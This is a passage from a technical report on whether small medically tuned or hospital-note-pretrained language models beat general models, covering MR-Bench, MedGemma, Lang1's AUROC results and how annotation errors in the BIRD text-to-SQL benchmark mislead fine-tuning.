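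Qwen3-8B, a general model, averaged 66.0% without any medical tuning. Even a general Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, which reasons at length before answering, averaged 62.5% and beat all 13 medical models. But one of the eight tests is in Chinese, and this exaggerates the general models' advantage because the best medical models come from the Llama family, which is much weaker in Chinese than Qwen. BioMed-R1-8B scored 40.4% on that test and Qwen3-8B scored 66.8%. Without it, Qwen3-8B's average lead over BioMed-R1-8B shrinks from 4.7 points to 1.7, and BioMed-R1-8B scores higher on four of the remaining seven tests.

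The researchers also built a new test, MR-Bench, because they considered exam questions a poor guide to clinical work. Some MedQA questions refer to an image that the test doesn't include. Another model usually has to grade answers to open-ended questions, and the score can depend on which model does it. On 500 questions from one such test, the same answers scored 0.247 when GPT-4.1 graded them and 0.420 when GPT-4.1 mini did.

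MR-Bench therefore uses multiple-choice questions about real hospital admissions. The researchers drew 1,000 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised hospital records, 250 from each of four periods to cover changes in medical practice. A model reads the patient's diagnoses, history, allergies and medication on admission. In one task, it picks the drug missing from the prescription list, and the wrong options include drugs known to interact badly with the right one. In the other, it picks the procedures the patient needed. Each question has eight options and can have more than one right answer.

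The table shows average accuracy before and after medical tuning for six of the medical models, with two general models for comparison.

| Model | Starting model | Standard tests | MR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 44.0% → 51.6% | 37.1% → 26.9% |
| m1-7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6% → 59.8% | 40.4% → 39.1% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6% → 58.4% | 40.4% → 41.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% → 57.8% | 28.5% → 37.3% |
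| BioMed-R1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% → 61.3% | 28.5% → 39.7% |
| MedS3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% → 58.5% | 28.5% → 43.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | none (untuned) | 66.0% | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 | none (untuned) | not tested | 64.1% |

Three of the 13 medical models did worse on MR-Bench than their starting models. MedGemma 4B lost 10 points. ClinicalGPT-R1 lost 8, but it also did badly on the standard tests, and the researchers suspect its published weights are faulty. m1-7B lost 1.3 points, which could easily be chance.

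Medical tuning raised the MR-Bench scores of all nine Llama-based models by 23% to 52% relative to their starting scores, so it helped them with hospital records as well as exams. None of them beat the untuned Qwen3-8B, a good small general model, although MedS3-8B came within 0.3 points. All nine scored far below GPT-5, a much larger model.

The two HuatuoGPT models had the same kind of tuning but different starting models. On MR-Bench, the tuning added 8.8 points to Llama 3.1, which started at 28.5%, and 0.6 points to Qwen2.5, which started at 40.4%. The tuned Llama model still scored below the untuned Qwen2.5. A large gain from tuning may therefore reflect the weakness of the starting model more than the quality of the medical data.

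### Google's medical models and their general versions

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence in favour of medical tuning. It tested 61 models, including Google's MedGemma models and the general Gemma 3 models they were built from, on 30 medical benchmarks. On the 19 benchmarks that a program can grade, MedGemma 4B had a weighted average win rate of 0.378, compared with 0.321 for Gemma 3 4B. For the versions with 27 billion parameters, the rates were 0.502 and 0.461. MedGemma also scored higher than Gemma 3 on most of the individual benchmarks.

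Warner and colleagues conclude that adapting a model to medicine can be quite useful, which seems to contradict the 2024 studies. Differences in grading may explain part of the disagreement. Warner's team noticed that smaller models and medical models were more likely to ignore formatting instructions while still giving the right answer, so they wrote a program that accepts the answer's letter, its full text or both. Jeong and colleagues graded more strictly in their main comparison. When they instead forced every model to answer with one of the letters, the medical models lost 14.6% of comparisons on exam-type questions without worked examples, down from 34.8%, and won 16.9%, up from 9.0%.

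MedGemma 27B also did well on open-ended questions about HIV care. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) asked ten models questions ranging from basic facts to long patient histories, and had GPT-4o grade the answers. MedGemma 27B came third, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ahead of its general version, Gemma 3 27B. The two other medical models, both with 70 billion parameters, finished lower, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for medical models. MedGemma 27B is about twice the size limit for a small model in this report.

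Gains from fine-tuning can be narrow. Google trained the first MedGemma 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, without EHRQA, a set of questions about synthetic patient records. It added 9,809 EHRQA question-and-answer pairs to the training data for version 1.5. According to Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), accuracy on EHRQA questions held out of training rose from 67.6% to 89.6%. On EHRNoteQA, which has 962 questions about real discharge summaries and was not used to develop either model, accuracy rose only from 79.4% to 80.4%.

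The second test left plenty of room for improvement, since Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model of the same size, scored 90.6% on it. Version 1.5 also had other new training data, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But its gains of 22 points on one kind of record and 1 point on another are consistent with it having learned the structure of the synthetic records rather than a general skill at reading patients' notes.

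Other gains carried over better. On MedXpertQA, a set of specialist-level questions that Google also kept out of development, the version with images rose from 18.8% to 26.4%. Gemini 3 Pro, a large general model, scored 74.4%.

### Why medical tuning can lower a score

One possible cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses existing abilities as it trains on new material. Fine-tuning changes parameters that they also depend on, and a training set of only medical questions does not reinforce non-medical abilities.

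Six of the nine medical models built on Llama did worse than their starting models on the survey's Chinese test, although their averages over the eight tests rose. AlphaMed-8B gained 19 points on MedQA and lost 13 on the Chinese test.

Dorfner and colleagues found a more dangerous loss when they tested models on long patient records. OpenBioLLM-70B almost matched Llama 3 70B Instruct on questions whose answers were in the records, scoring 80.2% against 81.7%. But it scored only 62.9% at recognising when the records didn't contain the answer, while Llama scored 91.7%. When a model fails to recognise this, a doctor would get an invented answer instead of a warning that the information is missing. Li and Wagle's small classifier had similar trouble with "none of these".

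Developers can reduce forgetting by continuing to train on some of the old material. Google included text and images from Gemma's original training data in the mixture for MedGemma 1.5. Even so, MedGemma 1.5 scored 67.6% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, compared with 73.4% for the first MedGemma. Its score on SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, fell from 72.3 to 59.8, although SLAKE is scored by word overlap, which can penalise a correct answer in different wording. Kaplan and colleagues instead try to reduce forgetting by penalising a model for drifting from its earlier answers.

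Sometimes a model still has the knowledge but no longer answers in the expected form. BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost all its clinical-note comparisons when the prompt included no worked examples, often because it refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant. When Jeong and colleagues restricted it to the allowed answers, it won half of the comparisons and lost 37.5%. Unusable answers are a problem for users whatever the cause, but a developer can easily fix the format with a better prompt or a restricted set of outputs, neither of which would restore lost medical knowledge.

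The training data may also be a cause. The survey notes that medical tuning sets come largely from exams or synthetic text, which are quite different from hospital records. An exam question usually gives the relevant findings and has one right answer, while a record is long, untidy and full of irrelevant details. MedGemma 4B seems to fit this explanation, since it improved on exams but got worse on MR-Bench.

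However, exam-style data isn't harmful in general, because most of the Llama models trained on similar material and improved on MR-Bench. MedGemma 4B's score fell by only 2 points on questions about the missing drug but by 18 on questions about procedures, which can have several right answers. A model that has learned to pick exactly one option would lose points there even if its medical judgment were unchanged. On EHRNoteQA, whose questions also come from MIMIC-IV records but have a single right answer, the first MedGemma 4B scored slightly higher than Gemma 3 4B (79.4% vs. 78.0%). Training on a hospital's own records would address the mismatch more directly than any change to the exam questions.

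### How newer general models overtake tuned ones

Medical tuning takes time, and general models improve in the meantime. In the Medmarks results, tuning raised the 4-billion-parameter Gemma's score from 0.321 to 0.378. Qwen3 4B Thinking, a general model of the same size, scored 0.483, almost as much as MedGemma 27B. Its lead over the untuned Gemma was nearly three times the gain from medical tuning. On MedQA, Google's MedGemma 1.5 scored 69.1% and Qwen3 VL 4B scored 76.8%. According to the report, Qwen3 VL came out about half a year after the Gemma 3 model that MedGemma was built on.

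BioMistral may be a smaller example of the same thing. It beat version 0.1 of Mistral 7B Instruct on exam questions in one study and lost to version 0.2 on journal cases in the other. The tests differ, so the change of version can't be the whole explanation, but version 0.2 would have given a developer a stronger starting model.

General models may improve at medicine partly because their developers already train them on the texts used to train medical models. Almost all the medical models in the 2024 comparison relied on PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and public pretraining collections often include PubMed articles. Jeong and colleagues suggest that training on these articles again adds little. In the follow-up study, medical models that started from Llama 3 won less often than those that started from Llama 2, which is consistent with this explanation.

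Comparisons between medical and general models often mix the effect of tuning with that of age, so *PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) lists the release date of every model tested on its questions from psychiatry textbooks. The seven medical models came out between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, a period in which general models changed a great deal.

Developers can try to repeat the tuning on each new general model, but the results so far are mixed. Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, started from Qwen2.5 and beat it in Medmarks by 0.552 to 0.500, though Baichuan-M2 reasons before answering and that version of Qwen2.5 doesn't. The newer general model Qwen3 30B scored slightly higher on the same benchmarks, at 0.559. On open-ended questions, Baichuan-M2 clearly beat Qwen3, by 0.476 to 0.413. Other models graded those answers, so the lead may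 depend partly on the choice of graders.

### Where a 4-billion-parameter medical model beats a much larger one

MedGemma 1.5 4B beats Gemini 3 Pro on some kinds of medical image. The table compares both models with Qwen3 VL 4B, a small general-purpose model that can also process images.

| Test | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Qwen3 VL 4B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing-exam questions (MedQA) | 69.1% | 76.8% | 95.1% |
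| Questions about discharge summaries (EHRNoteQA) | 80.4% | 90.6% | 95.0% |
| Skin conditions in photographs | 73.5% | 68.0% | 84.0% |
| Tissue samples under the microscope | 70.0% | 41.8% | 59.1% |
| Diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs | 76.8% | 41.9% | 63.4% |
| Conditions in MRI scans | 64.7% | 49.6% | 55.5% |

The small medical model trails even the general model of its own size on text, but it leads Gemini 3 Pro by 9 to 13 points on tissue samples, retinal photographs and MRI scans. Its MRI score is still modest, since half the scans for each condition are positive and guessing would score 50%.

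The difference probably comes from the data available to each model. Developers of general models can collect medical articles and exam questions from the web, but hospitals and clinics hold most of the scans with reliable labels. For version 1.5, Google added 167,674 MRI examples from a network of US imaging centres and 335,825 digitised tissue slides with their written diagnoses. A small model can train on such data, which, like the private judgments of Bridgewater's investors, even a very large model may not have seen.

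These image tests mostly use new examples from sources that MedGemma trained on. The MRI test, for instance, comes from the same imaging centres as the MRI training data, so MedGemma's lead might be smaller on scans from another hospital. Google's team also optimised the prompts for MedGemma 1.5 by hand and reports that changes in wording sometimes had a significant effect on scores.

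## Training on a hospital's own records

MedGemma's lead on scans came from hospital images that are mostly missing from the web. Hospital staff also write notes about every patient, and privacy rules keep nearly all of these notes out of the public data used to train general models.

Several research groups have pretrained small models on such notes. Unlike the instruction tuning used for most medical chat models, pretraining needs no written questions or answers, so a hospital can use every note it has. The researchers then fine-tune each model on a smaller set of notes for which they know the patient's outcome, such as whether the patient came back within a month.

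### Lang1 and its five predictions

*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Lang1, a family of models with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Researchers at New York University and its hospital group, NYU Langone Health, trained Lang1 from scratch on 80 billion tokens of the group's notes and 627 billion tokens of web text, sampling equally from the two. The notes cover 11.7 million patients from 2003 to 2023. Training the 1-billion-parameter model took about 30 days on 64 GPUs. Renting the GPUs for that long would cost about $180,000.

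The team then fine-tuned the models to make five predictions from a patient's note, each in the form of a multiple-choice question:

- whether the patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge
- whether the patient will die during the stay
- how long the stay will last, in four ranges
- whether the insurer will refuse the claim
- how heavy the patient's burden of chronic illness is, in five ranges of a standard score

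The training sets ranged from about 42,000 labelled notes for insurance claims to 362,000 for readmission.

Accuracy would be a poor measure here. Only about 1.8% of the patients died in hospital, so a model that always predicted survival would be right 98% of the time and useless. The team used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. Pick one patient at random who came back to hospital and one who didn't. The AUROC is the probability that the model gave the first patient the higher risk, with a tie counting as half:

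AUROC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

where s₁ is the risk score of the patient who came back and s₀ that of the patient who didn't. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Suppose a model gives risks of 30% and 10% to two patients who came back, and 20%, 8% and 5% to three who didn't. Of the six possible pairs, it ranks five correctly, so its AUROC is 83%.

All the test notes date from 2024, after the last note used in training, which makes the test harder and more realistic. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that NYUTron, the group's earlier model, predicted readmission with an AUROC of 84.1% on notes from the training period and 80.2% on later ones.

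### Lang1 against larger models

| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuning | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B | 1 billion | one task at a time | 85.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | one task at a time | about 83% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 70 billion | LoRA | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | none | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | all five tasks at once | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | not published | none | 59.5% |

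The paper compares Lang1's 85.2% with 72.4% for a tuned Llama of the same size, a lead of almost 13 points. But the 72.4% matches the scores for a Llama tuned on all five tasks at once in an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Jiang, Oermann and Chen (2025). The team tuned Lang1 on one task at a time to reach 85.2%. When they tuned Llama the same way, it scored about 10 points higher, which reduces Lang1's lead to between two and three points. Lang1 does have a practical advantage, since one copy can handle all five tasks with a loss of only 0.4 points.

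The 70-billion-parameter model also did worse than the 1-billion-parameter Llama tuned on single tasks, though its larger size is very unlikely to be the reason. The team couldn't fit full fine-tuning of the larger model on their eight GPUs, so they trained a rank-8 adapter on two of the weight matrices in each attention layer. Thinking Machines' warnings about using LoRA only on attention layers and with large training sets probably both apply here. The result shows what a hospital with one machine can achieve, but it is weak evidence of how a fully tuned 70-billion-parameter model would do.

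Size mattered little among the models pretrained on NYU's notes. The 7-billion-parameter Lang1 scored only marginally higher than the 1-billion-parameter version, and Lang1's average was only slightly above the 109-million-parameter NYUTron's.

The untuned models did well on only one task. DeepSeek R1 reached 94.2% at predicting death, 1.7 points behind Lang1, but no more than 71.1% on the other four. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the signs of approaching death are well described in published medical literature. The best untuned model was furthest behind Lang1 on insurance denials, by about 24 points. An insurer's habits in refusing claims resemble the private judgments behind Bridgewater's labels.

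GPT-4o's 59.5% is probably too low. The version the team used didn't provide its probabilities, so they asked it each question ten times and counted the answers, which allowed only eleven possible risk scores and created many ties. For the chronic-illness task, they used a single answer. Neither GPT-4o nor DeepSeek R1 received worked examples, and both are now well behind the best general models. NYU's notes are private, so outsiders can't run newer models on them, although the team plans to offer testing as a secure service.

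Every model in the fine-tuning comparison received only the first 512 tokens of each note, though the average discharge note is about 1,000 words long. Using whole notes made no significant difference to the untuned models, but the team didn't test this with the tuned ones.

### What the notes contributed

Lang1 learned to predict outcomes only from the labelled notes. During pretraining on notes, its scores on reading-comprehension questions rose steadily, but its AUROC on the hospital tasks stayed close to 50% or below.

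Pretraining helped the model learn from fewer labels. Jiang and colleagues compared Lang1-1B with Bio-Medical-Llama-3.2-1B, a version of Llama further pretrained on published biomedical text. Lang1 predicted readmission better with every amount of labelled data they tested, from 100 notes to 362,259, and its lead was largest, 17.9 points, with 100 notes.

With all 362,259 notes, the pretrained Lang1 scored 4.7 points higher on readmission than a copy that started from random weights, or 7.0 points higher in the 2025 version. Llama, pretrained on about nine trillion tokens of general text, scored 72% on the same task, at most two or three points better than a model with no pretraining. Pretraining on general text seems to have helped little on this task once there were enough labels.

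The results for NYUTron are similar. It scored 79.9% on predicting readmission, 2.4 to 3.2 points higher than models pretrained only on non-clinical text. A conventional program that used four standard facts about each patient, including length of stay and recent emergency visits, scored 5.4 points lower than NYUTron. A hospital deciding whether to build its own model would weigh gains of this size against the cost.

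### The test in Boston

A model that has trained on one hospital's notes might have learned that hospital's habits and little else. To check, the NYU team tested Lang1-1B and Llama 3.2 1B on MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the MIMIC-IV database, with records from intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They fine-tuned each model twice, once on New York notes and once on Boston notes. The AUROC scores on Boston patients, given in the 2025 version of the paper, were:

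| Prediction | Fine-tuned on notes from | Lang1-1B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | New York | 66.4% | 60.8% |
| Readmission | Boston | 67.7% | 58.3% |
| Death in hospital | New York | 83.7% | 83.1% |
| Death in hospital | Boston | 85.5% | 77.3% |
| Length of stay | New York | 65.2% | 61.6% |
| Length of stay | Boston | 64.8% | 55.2% |

Without fine-tuning, both models scored between 43% and 55%.

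Lang1 did about as well in Boston when trained on New York's labels as when trained on Boston's own. The differences were at most 1.8 points, roughly within the margins of error.

The New York-tuned Lang1 still scored 10 to 12 points lower on Boston patients than on New York patients. Much of the drop probably reflects a harder test, because the Boston-tuned Lang1 also scored low, but some of it may be a real loss from changing hospitals. New York supplied 362,000 labelled notes for readmission and Boston about 42,000. For the other two predictions, New York supplied 335,000 and Boston about 4,500. The Boston-tuned model matched the New York-tuned one with far fewer examples, so it might have done better with as many.

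Llama did better with New York's labels than with Boston's on all three predictions, by 2.5 to 6.4 points. The advantage disappeared when the team cut New York's readmission set to the size of Boston's, so it came from the number of labels. A hospital that starts from a general model and has few labelled notes of its own may do better using a larger hospital's notes.

In this comparison, pretraining on notes helped most when labels were scarce. Lang1 led Llama by 0.6 to 5.6 points with New York's plentiful labels and by 8.2 to 9.6 points with Boston's scarce ones. Lang1's pretraining included no Boston notes, so part of what it learned from New York's must be common to notes in both cities.

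The Boston test included no model larger than Lang1. Llama 3.2 1B is the same size, so it is unknown whether Lang1 would keep its lead there over a tuned 70-billion-parameter model or an untuned frontier model. The team also didn't test insurance denials or chronic illness in Boston, and denials are the outcome most likely to depend on local practice. Both sites are academic hospitals in the north-eastern United States, so results might differ at a rural hospital or in another country.

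### Other tests at a second site

NYU Langone's *Creating Foundational AI Models for the Health System* reports that NYUTron did worse when it moved between NYU's Manhattan and Brooklyn hospitals, which have different patients. The team recovered the loss by fine-tuning on local notes. Jiang and colleagues found the same drop in both directions, and local fine-tuning gave the better score at each site.

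A classifier for patients' messages in China kept its lead over larger models at a second site. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned MacBERT, which has about 100 million parameters, to sort one hospital's online enquiries into eight categories, such as prescription renewals and questions about test results. They then tested it, without further training, on 497 enquiries to Haodf, a nationwide platform. They scored the models by weighted-average F1 across the eight categories.

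| Model | Own hospital | Haodf |
|---|---|---|
| MacBERT, 0.1 billion, tuned | 0.680 | 0.582 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, untuned | 0.585 | 0.389 |
| HuatuoGPT-II, 7 billion, untuned medical model | 0.595 | 0.390 |

MacBERT, the tuned model, lost 10 points on the new platform, while the untuned models lost about 20. Xu and colleagues conclude that untuned models are brittle when patients' language changes. But those models had never adapted to the first hospital, so they had no local advantage to lose. Their drop suggests that the Haodf messages were harder to sort or fitted the eight categories less well. MacBERT had learned from the labels how the annotators applied those categories, which would help it on both platforms. The larger models were given no worked examples, so the test can't show how they would do with better instructions. The paper's abstract gives HuatuoGPT-II's score on Haodf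 as 0.190, which conflicts with the results table.

### Pathology reports in British Columbia

Cancer registries record every tumour in a population by reading pathology reports, in which specialists describe tissue samples. In *Small or Large?* (2025), Gondara, Sayle and colleagues compared models on three tasks that involved sorting these reports at the British Columbia Cancer Registry. The easy task was to decide whether a report describes a tumour that the registry has to record. The medium task was to assign the report to one of 19 tumour groups. The hard task was to identify which of six types of leukaemia a report describes, with only 1,000 training reports.

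They fine-tuned several small BERT-type classifiers, including RoBERTa, which is a general model, and GatorTron, which was pretrained on a large amount of clinical text. They also made a second version of each by continuing its pretraining on a million of the registry's unlabelled reports. The scores are F1, averaged so that every category counts equally.

| Model | Easy task (40,000 reports) | Middle task (16,000) | Hard task (1,000) |
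|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo, 12 billion, untuned | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa, 125 million | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa, plus registry reports | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| GatorTron, 345 million | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| GatorTron, plus registry reports | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Pretraining on the registry's reports made almost no difference on the easy task, but on the hard task it raised RoBERTa's score by 0.10 and GatorTron's by 0.11. A model can learn the vocabulary of pathology from 40,000 labelled examples alone, but with only 1,000 it also needs the unlabelled reports. Lang1's lead was also widest when labels were scarce.

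Two of the tuned small models scored below the untuned Mistral on the hard task, although the abstract reports that the tuned models consistently beat it. RoBERTa scored 0.61 and PathologyBERT, a model pretrained on pathology reports, scored 0.60, compared with Mistral's 0.65. A hospital with few labels and no suitable pretrained model would have done better prompting Mistral than tuning a small model.

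The hard task had only 447 test reports, and Gondara and colleagues give no margins of error, so gaps of a few points on that task mean little. Their "large" model, at 12 billion parameters, is small by the standards of this report. They left it untuned to reflect the limited resources of real registries, so their results don't separate the effect of size from that of tuning.

### An older measurement of how much size notes can replace

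An earlier study, *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), fine-tuned the larger models too. It introduced Clinical-T5, versions of Google's T5 models trained from scratch on MIMIC notes. The researchers fine-tuned these and the ordinary T5 models, which were pretrained mainly on web text, on the same labelled data for three tasks: judging whether a doctor's statement follows from a sentence in a note, finding answers in radiology reports, and picking out follow-up instructions in discharge summaries. The first task was scored by accuracy and the other two by F1.

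| Model | Parameters | Statements | Radiology answers | Follow-up instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical-T5-Base | 220 million | 85.5 | 71.0 | 79.3 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 84.9 | 70.0 | 77.9 |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | 86.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| Clinical-T5-Large | 770 million | 87.2 | 74.5 | 80.0 |

The smallest clinical model slightly beat a general model 3.5 times its size. It lost to a general model 13.5 times its size on two of the three tasks and won on the third. Training on notes therefore made up for a 3.5-fold difference in size, but not fully for a 13.5-fold one.

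A small model's ability to match a larger one also depends on how much clinical and biomedical text the small model was pretrained on. BioClinRoBERTa, which has 345 million parameters and was pretrained on far more such text than Clinical-T5, beat the 3-billion-parameter T5-XL on all three tasks.

Pretraining a smaller model from scratch is expensive, but the model is cheaper to use afterward. The researchers estimated that Clinical-T5-Large would need to process about 40 billion tokens to recover its training cost through savings over T5-XL. The University of Florida's health system produces about 15 billion tokens of notes a year, so the model would break even in about two and a half years if it read each note once, and sooner if it did several tasks.

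### Why notes can add what published medicine does not

General models have already been trained on much of published medicine, so training on it again adds little, as Jeong and colleagues suggested. Most hospital notes, however, are not in their training data. In the abstract of a 2025 talk at NYU, Jiang conjectured that the internet doesn't cover the specialised knowledge these hospital predictions need.

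Notes are also written differently from journal articles, which editors polish. A note may contain slips such as "no evidence of evidence of fracture", unexplained abbreviations, and half-finished tables. In the 2023 study, PubMedGPT, a 2.7-billion-parameter model pretrained on biomedical articles, scored about 10 points higher than GatorTron on the US medical licensing exam. GatorTron, about an eighth the size of PubMedGPT, did better on two of the three tasks that used notes. Knowing medicine and reading a chart are partly separate skills, which may be why medical chat models that did well on exams did so much worse on hospital records.

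Pretraining on general text still helps. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) used Mistral-7B to make four predictions from the events in MIMIC-IV records, with each event described in ordinary words. Leaving out further pretraining on health records lowered the AUROC on all four. But replacing the descriptions with bare clinical codes, with the same starting model and training stages, also cut the AUROC for predicting death in intensive care from 88.7% to 77.2%. The model was evidently using what it had learned about the words from general text.

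Patient privacy makes models trained on hospital notes hard to share, because a model can repeat parts of its training text, including details about patients. The University of Florida didn't release the multi-billion-parameter models it had trained on its notes. Hospitals without the money to train their own can take a model trained on MIMIC, a dataset researchers may obtain under a data agreement, and fine-tune it on local notes.

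## Writing database queries when the benchmark contains errors

Lang1 learned from recorded events, such as whether a patient came back to hospital within a month. For many other tasks, people have to write the correct answers by hand, and they make mistakes. In text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query, researchers have counted those mistakes and measured how they affect a fine-tuned model.

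SQL is the standard language for querying databases. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) gives a simple example in which a company keeps its orders in a table with a column for the year, and someone asks how many orders were placed in 2023. The right query is `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023`. Harder questions draw on several tables, and the model has to work out which columns the question refers to. Because the prompt describes the database, the task depends more on procedure than on remembered facts, like tool selection.

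BIRD, the benchmark researchers use most, has 12,751 question-query pairs over 95 databases from 37 professional fields. Many questions come with a hint that explains a term or gives a formula. A program marks each answer by running the model's query and the annotator's reference query on the same database and comparing the results. BIRD has a training set of about 9,500 questions, a hidden test set, and a development set of 1,534 questions that researchers use for most of their own testing. Mini-Dev contains 500 questions from the development set.

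### What the audits found

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had an AI model look for suspicious items in Mini-Dev, then checked each one by hand. They found errors in 263 of its 498 distinct questions, or 52.8%. An earlier audit by the company Arcwise had found 161.

An error could be in the question, the hint or the reference query. One question asks about pupils in grades 1 through 12, but its query uses a column that also counts kindergarten. Other queries leave out Formula 1 drivers who finished a race one or more laps behind the winner. In a separate sample of 100 development questions, 48 needed correction, including 41 that needed a change to the reference query.

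Many of the same researchers then audited the training data. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ReViSQL*, had SQL experts review 2,500 training questions, with a second expert checking each correction. The reference query was wrong in 52.1% of them, the question was flawed in 26.2% and the hint was wrong in 18.2%. In total, 61.1% of the training questions had at least one error, compared with 52.8% in Mini-Dev.

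The experts were strict. For example, if a question asked for the cheapest car and the query returned one car, they counted the query as wrong because two cars might share the lowest price. This kind of mistake changes the answer only when the database contains a tie. The 52.1% is therefore the share of queries an expert would rewrite, and the share that return a wrong answer on the current data is probably smaller.

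### How a model learns the annotators' mistakes

Suppose a college wants to know how many students have registered for a three-credit course. Its table has one row per registration, so a student taking two such courses appears twice. If 40 students hold 55 registrations, a plain `COUNT` of the student column returns 55, while `COUNT(DISTINCT ...)`, which ignores repeats, returns the correct 40. BIRD's annotators often left out `DISTINCT`. According to Zhu and colleagues, this omission biases models trained on the data against using `DISTINCT` and accounts for 23% of failures in testing.

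Testing on new questions usually shows whether a model has memorised its training set, but here it doesn't show whether the model has learned the annotators' mistakes, because they wrote the development questions with the same habits. If the reference query for a test question also lacks `DISTINCT`, a model that answers 55 is marked correct and a model that answers 40 is marked wrong. Fine-tuning on such data can raise a model's score on BIRD's own test by teaching it those mistakes, but the gain disappears when someone corrects the reference queries.

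Jin and Zhu reran 16 text-to-SQL systems on their sample of 100 questions, before and after correcting it. The score of CodeS-15B, a 15-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the task, fell from 56% to 52%. CHESS, a system that breaks the task into several steps, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. On two questions, the annotator had left out `DISTINCT`. CodeS-15B made the same mistake and was marked correct, while CHESS was marked wrong. Correcting the reference queries reversed both systems' marks on both questions.

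CodeS-15B's four-point fall could easily be chance, since nine of its answers went from wrong to right and 13 went from right to wrong. But two of the other three systems that lost accuracy also relied on BIRD's training data. Contextual-SQL chooses among candidate queries with a model tuned on the whole training set, and OpenSearch-SQL copies examples from that set into its prompts. They fell from first and second place to seventh and eleventh. However, OmniSQL, a 32-billion-parameter model trained partly on BIRD, improved after the correction.

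### Training the same model on original and corrected data

To measure the damage directly, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B in two separate reinforcement learning runs, one on the original training set of about 9,000 questions and the other on 2,462 questions that the experts had corrected. This is the same model that Bridgewater tuned for its document tasks, and it is too large for the result to be about small models. During training, the model could try out queries on the database before giving a final one. It received a reward of 1 if the final query returned the same result as the reference query and 0 otherwise.

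The researchers compared the two trained models on Mini-Dev with corrected reference queries and on two sets from Spider 2, a harder benchmark that neither model had trained on. Spider 2-SQLite has 135 questions, and its queries are about five times as long as BIRD's. Spider 2-Snow has 547 questions and requires the SQL dialect of Snowflake, a commercial database. The table shows the lead of the model trained on corrected data, first in an early version of the paper and then in the team's later Thinking Machines article, *Putting Task Expertise into RL*.

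| Test | Lead in the early paper | Lead in the later article |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-Dev, corrected queries | 9.0 points | 16 points |
| Spider 2-SQLite | not given | 12 points |
| Spider 2-Snow | 13.9 points | 14 points |

These leads are in percentage points, not relative gains, although both publications write them with a percent sign. A relative gain of 12% on a score of 30% would be less than 4 points. Elsewhere in their paper, Zhu and colleagues describe a score of 46.67% as 11.86% higher than one of 34.81%, which is the difference between the two scores. The 12-point lead on Spider 2-SQLite also corresponds to 16 of its 135 questions.

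The two publications disagree about the lead on Mini-Dev, which is also less informative than the lead on Spider 2. The same research group corrected both the training data and the final version of the Mini-Dev answer key. A model trained on its corrections could have picked up the group's habits, such as always allowing for ties, and scored better for that reason alone. Those habits would help much less on Spider 2, where other people wrote the reference queries. Since the lead there is about as large, the model must have learned something more general about writing queries from the corrected data, or at least avoided some bad habits that also hurt it elsewhere.

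The comparison doesn't separate those two possibilities, because it sets one trained model against another, not against the starting model. Avoiding damage during training probably explains a good part of the lead. Qwen3-235B became less accurate on corrected BIRD questions as it trained on the original data. Zhu and colleagues also trained Kimi-K2.6, an open model with about a trillion parameters, on the original data, and it ended up less accurate than before.

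Training rewards rose steadily in both runs, but accuracy on corrected questions rose only in the run with corrected data, so a team watching only its training figures would have missed the problem. Errors in the validation set, the held-out questions developers use to decide when to stop training, did similar harm. Using corrected validation questions, the researchers kept the model from step 290, which scored 85.9% on a fully corrected Mini-Dev. With uncorrected questions, they would have kept the model from step 30, which scored 77.3%.

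Spider 2 also contains errors. Jin and Zhu found them in 76 of the 121 Spider 2-Snow questions with public reference queries, or 62.8%, although Spider 2's maintainers have revised the queries since then. Some of these errors, such as a failure to remove duplicate rows, are similar to those in BIRD. They would favour the model trained on the original data, so the other model's real lead may be larger. The absolute scores are harder to trust. Even the best version of the tuned Qwen3-235B, which chose among 129 attempts at each question, scored only 46.7% on Spider 2-SQLite, and some of its failures may be due to errors in the reference queries.

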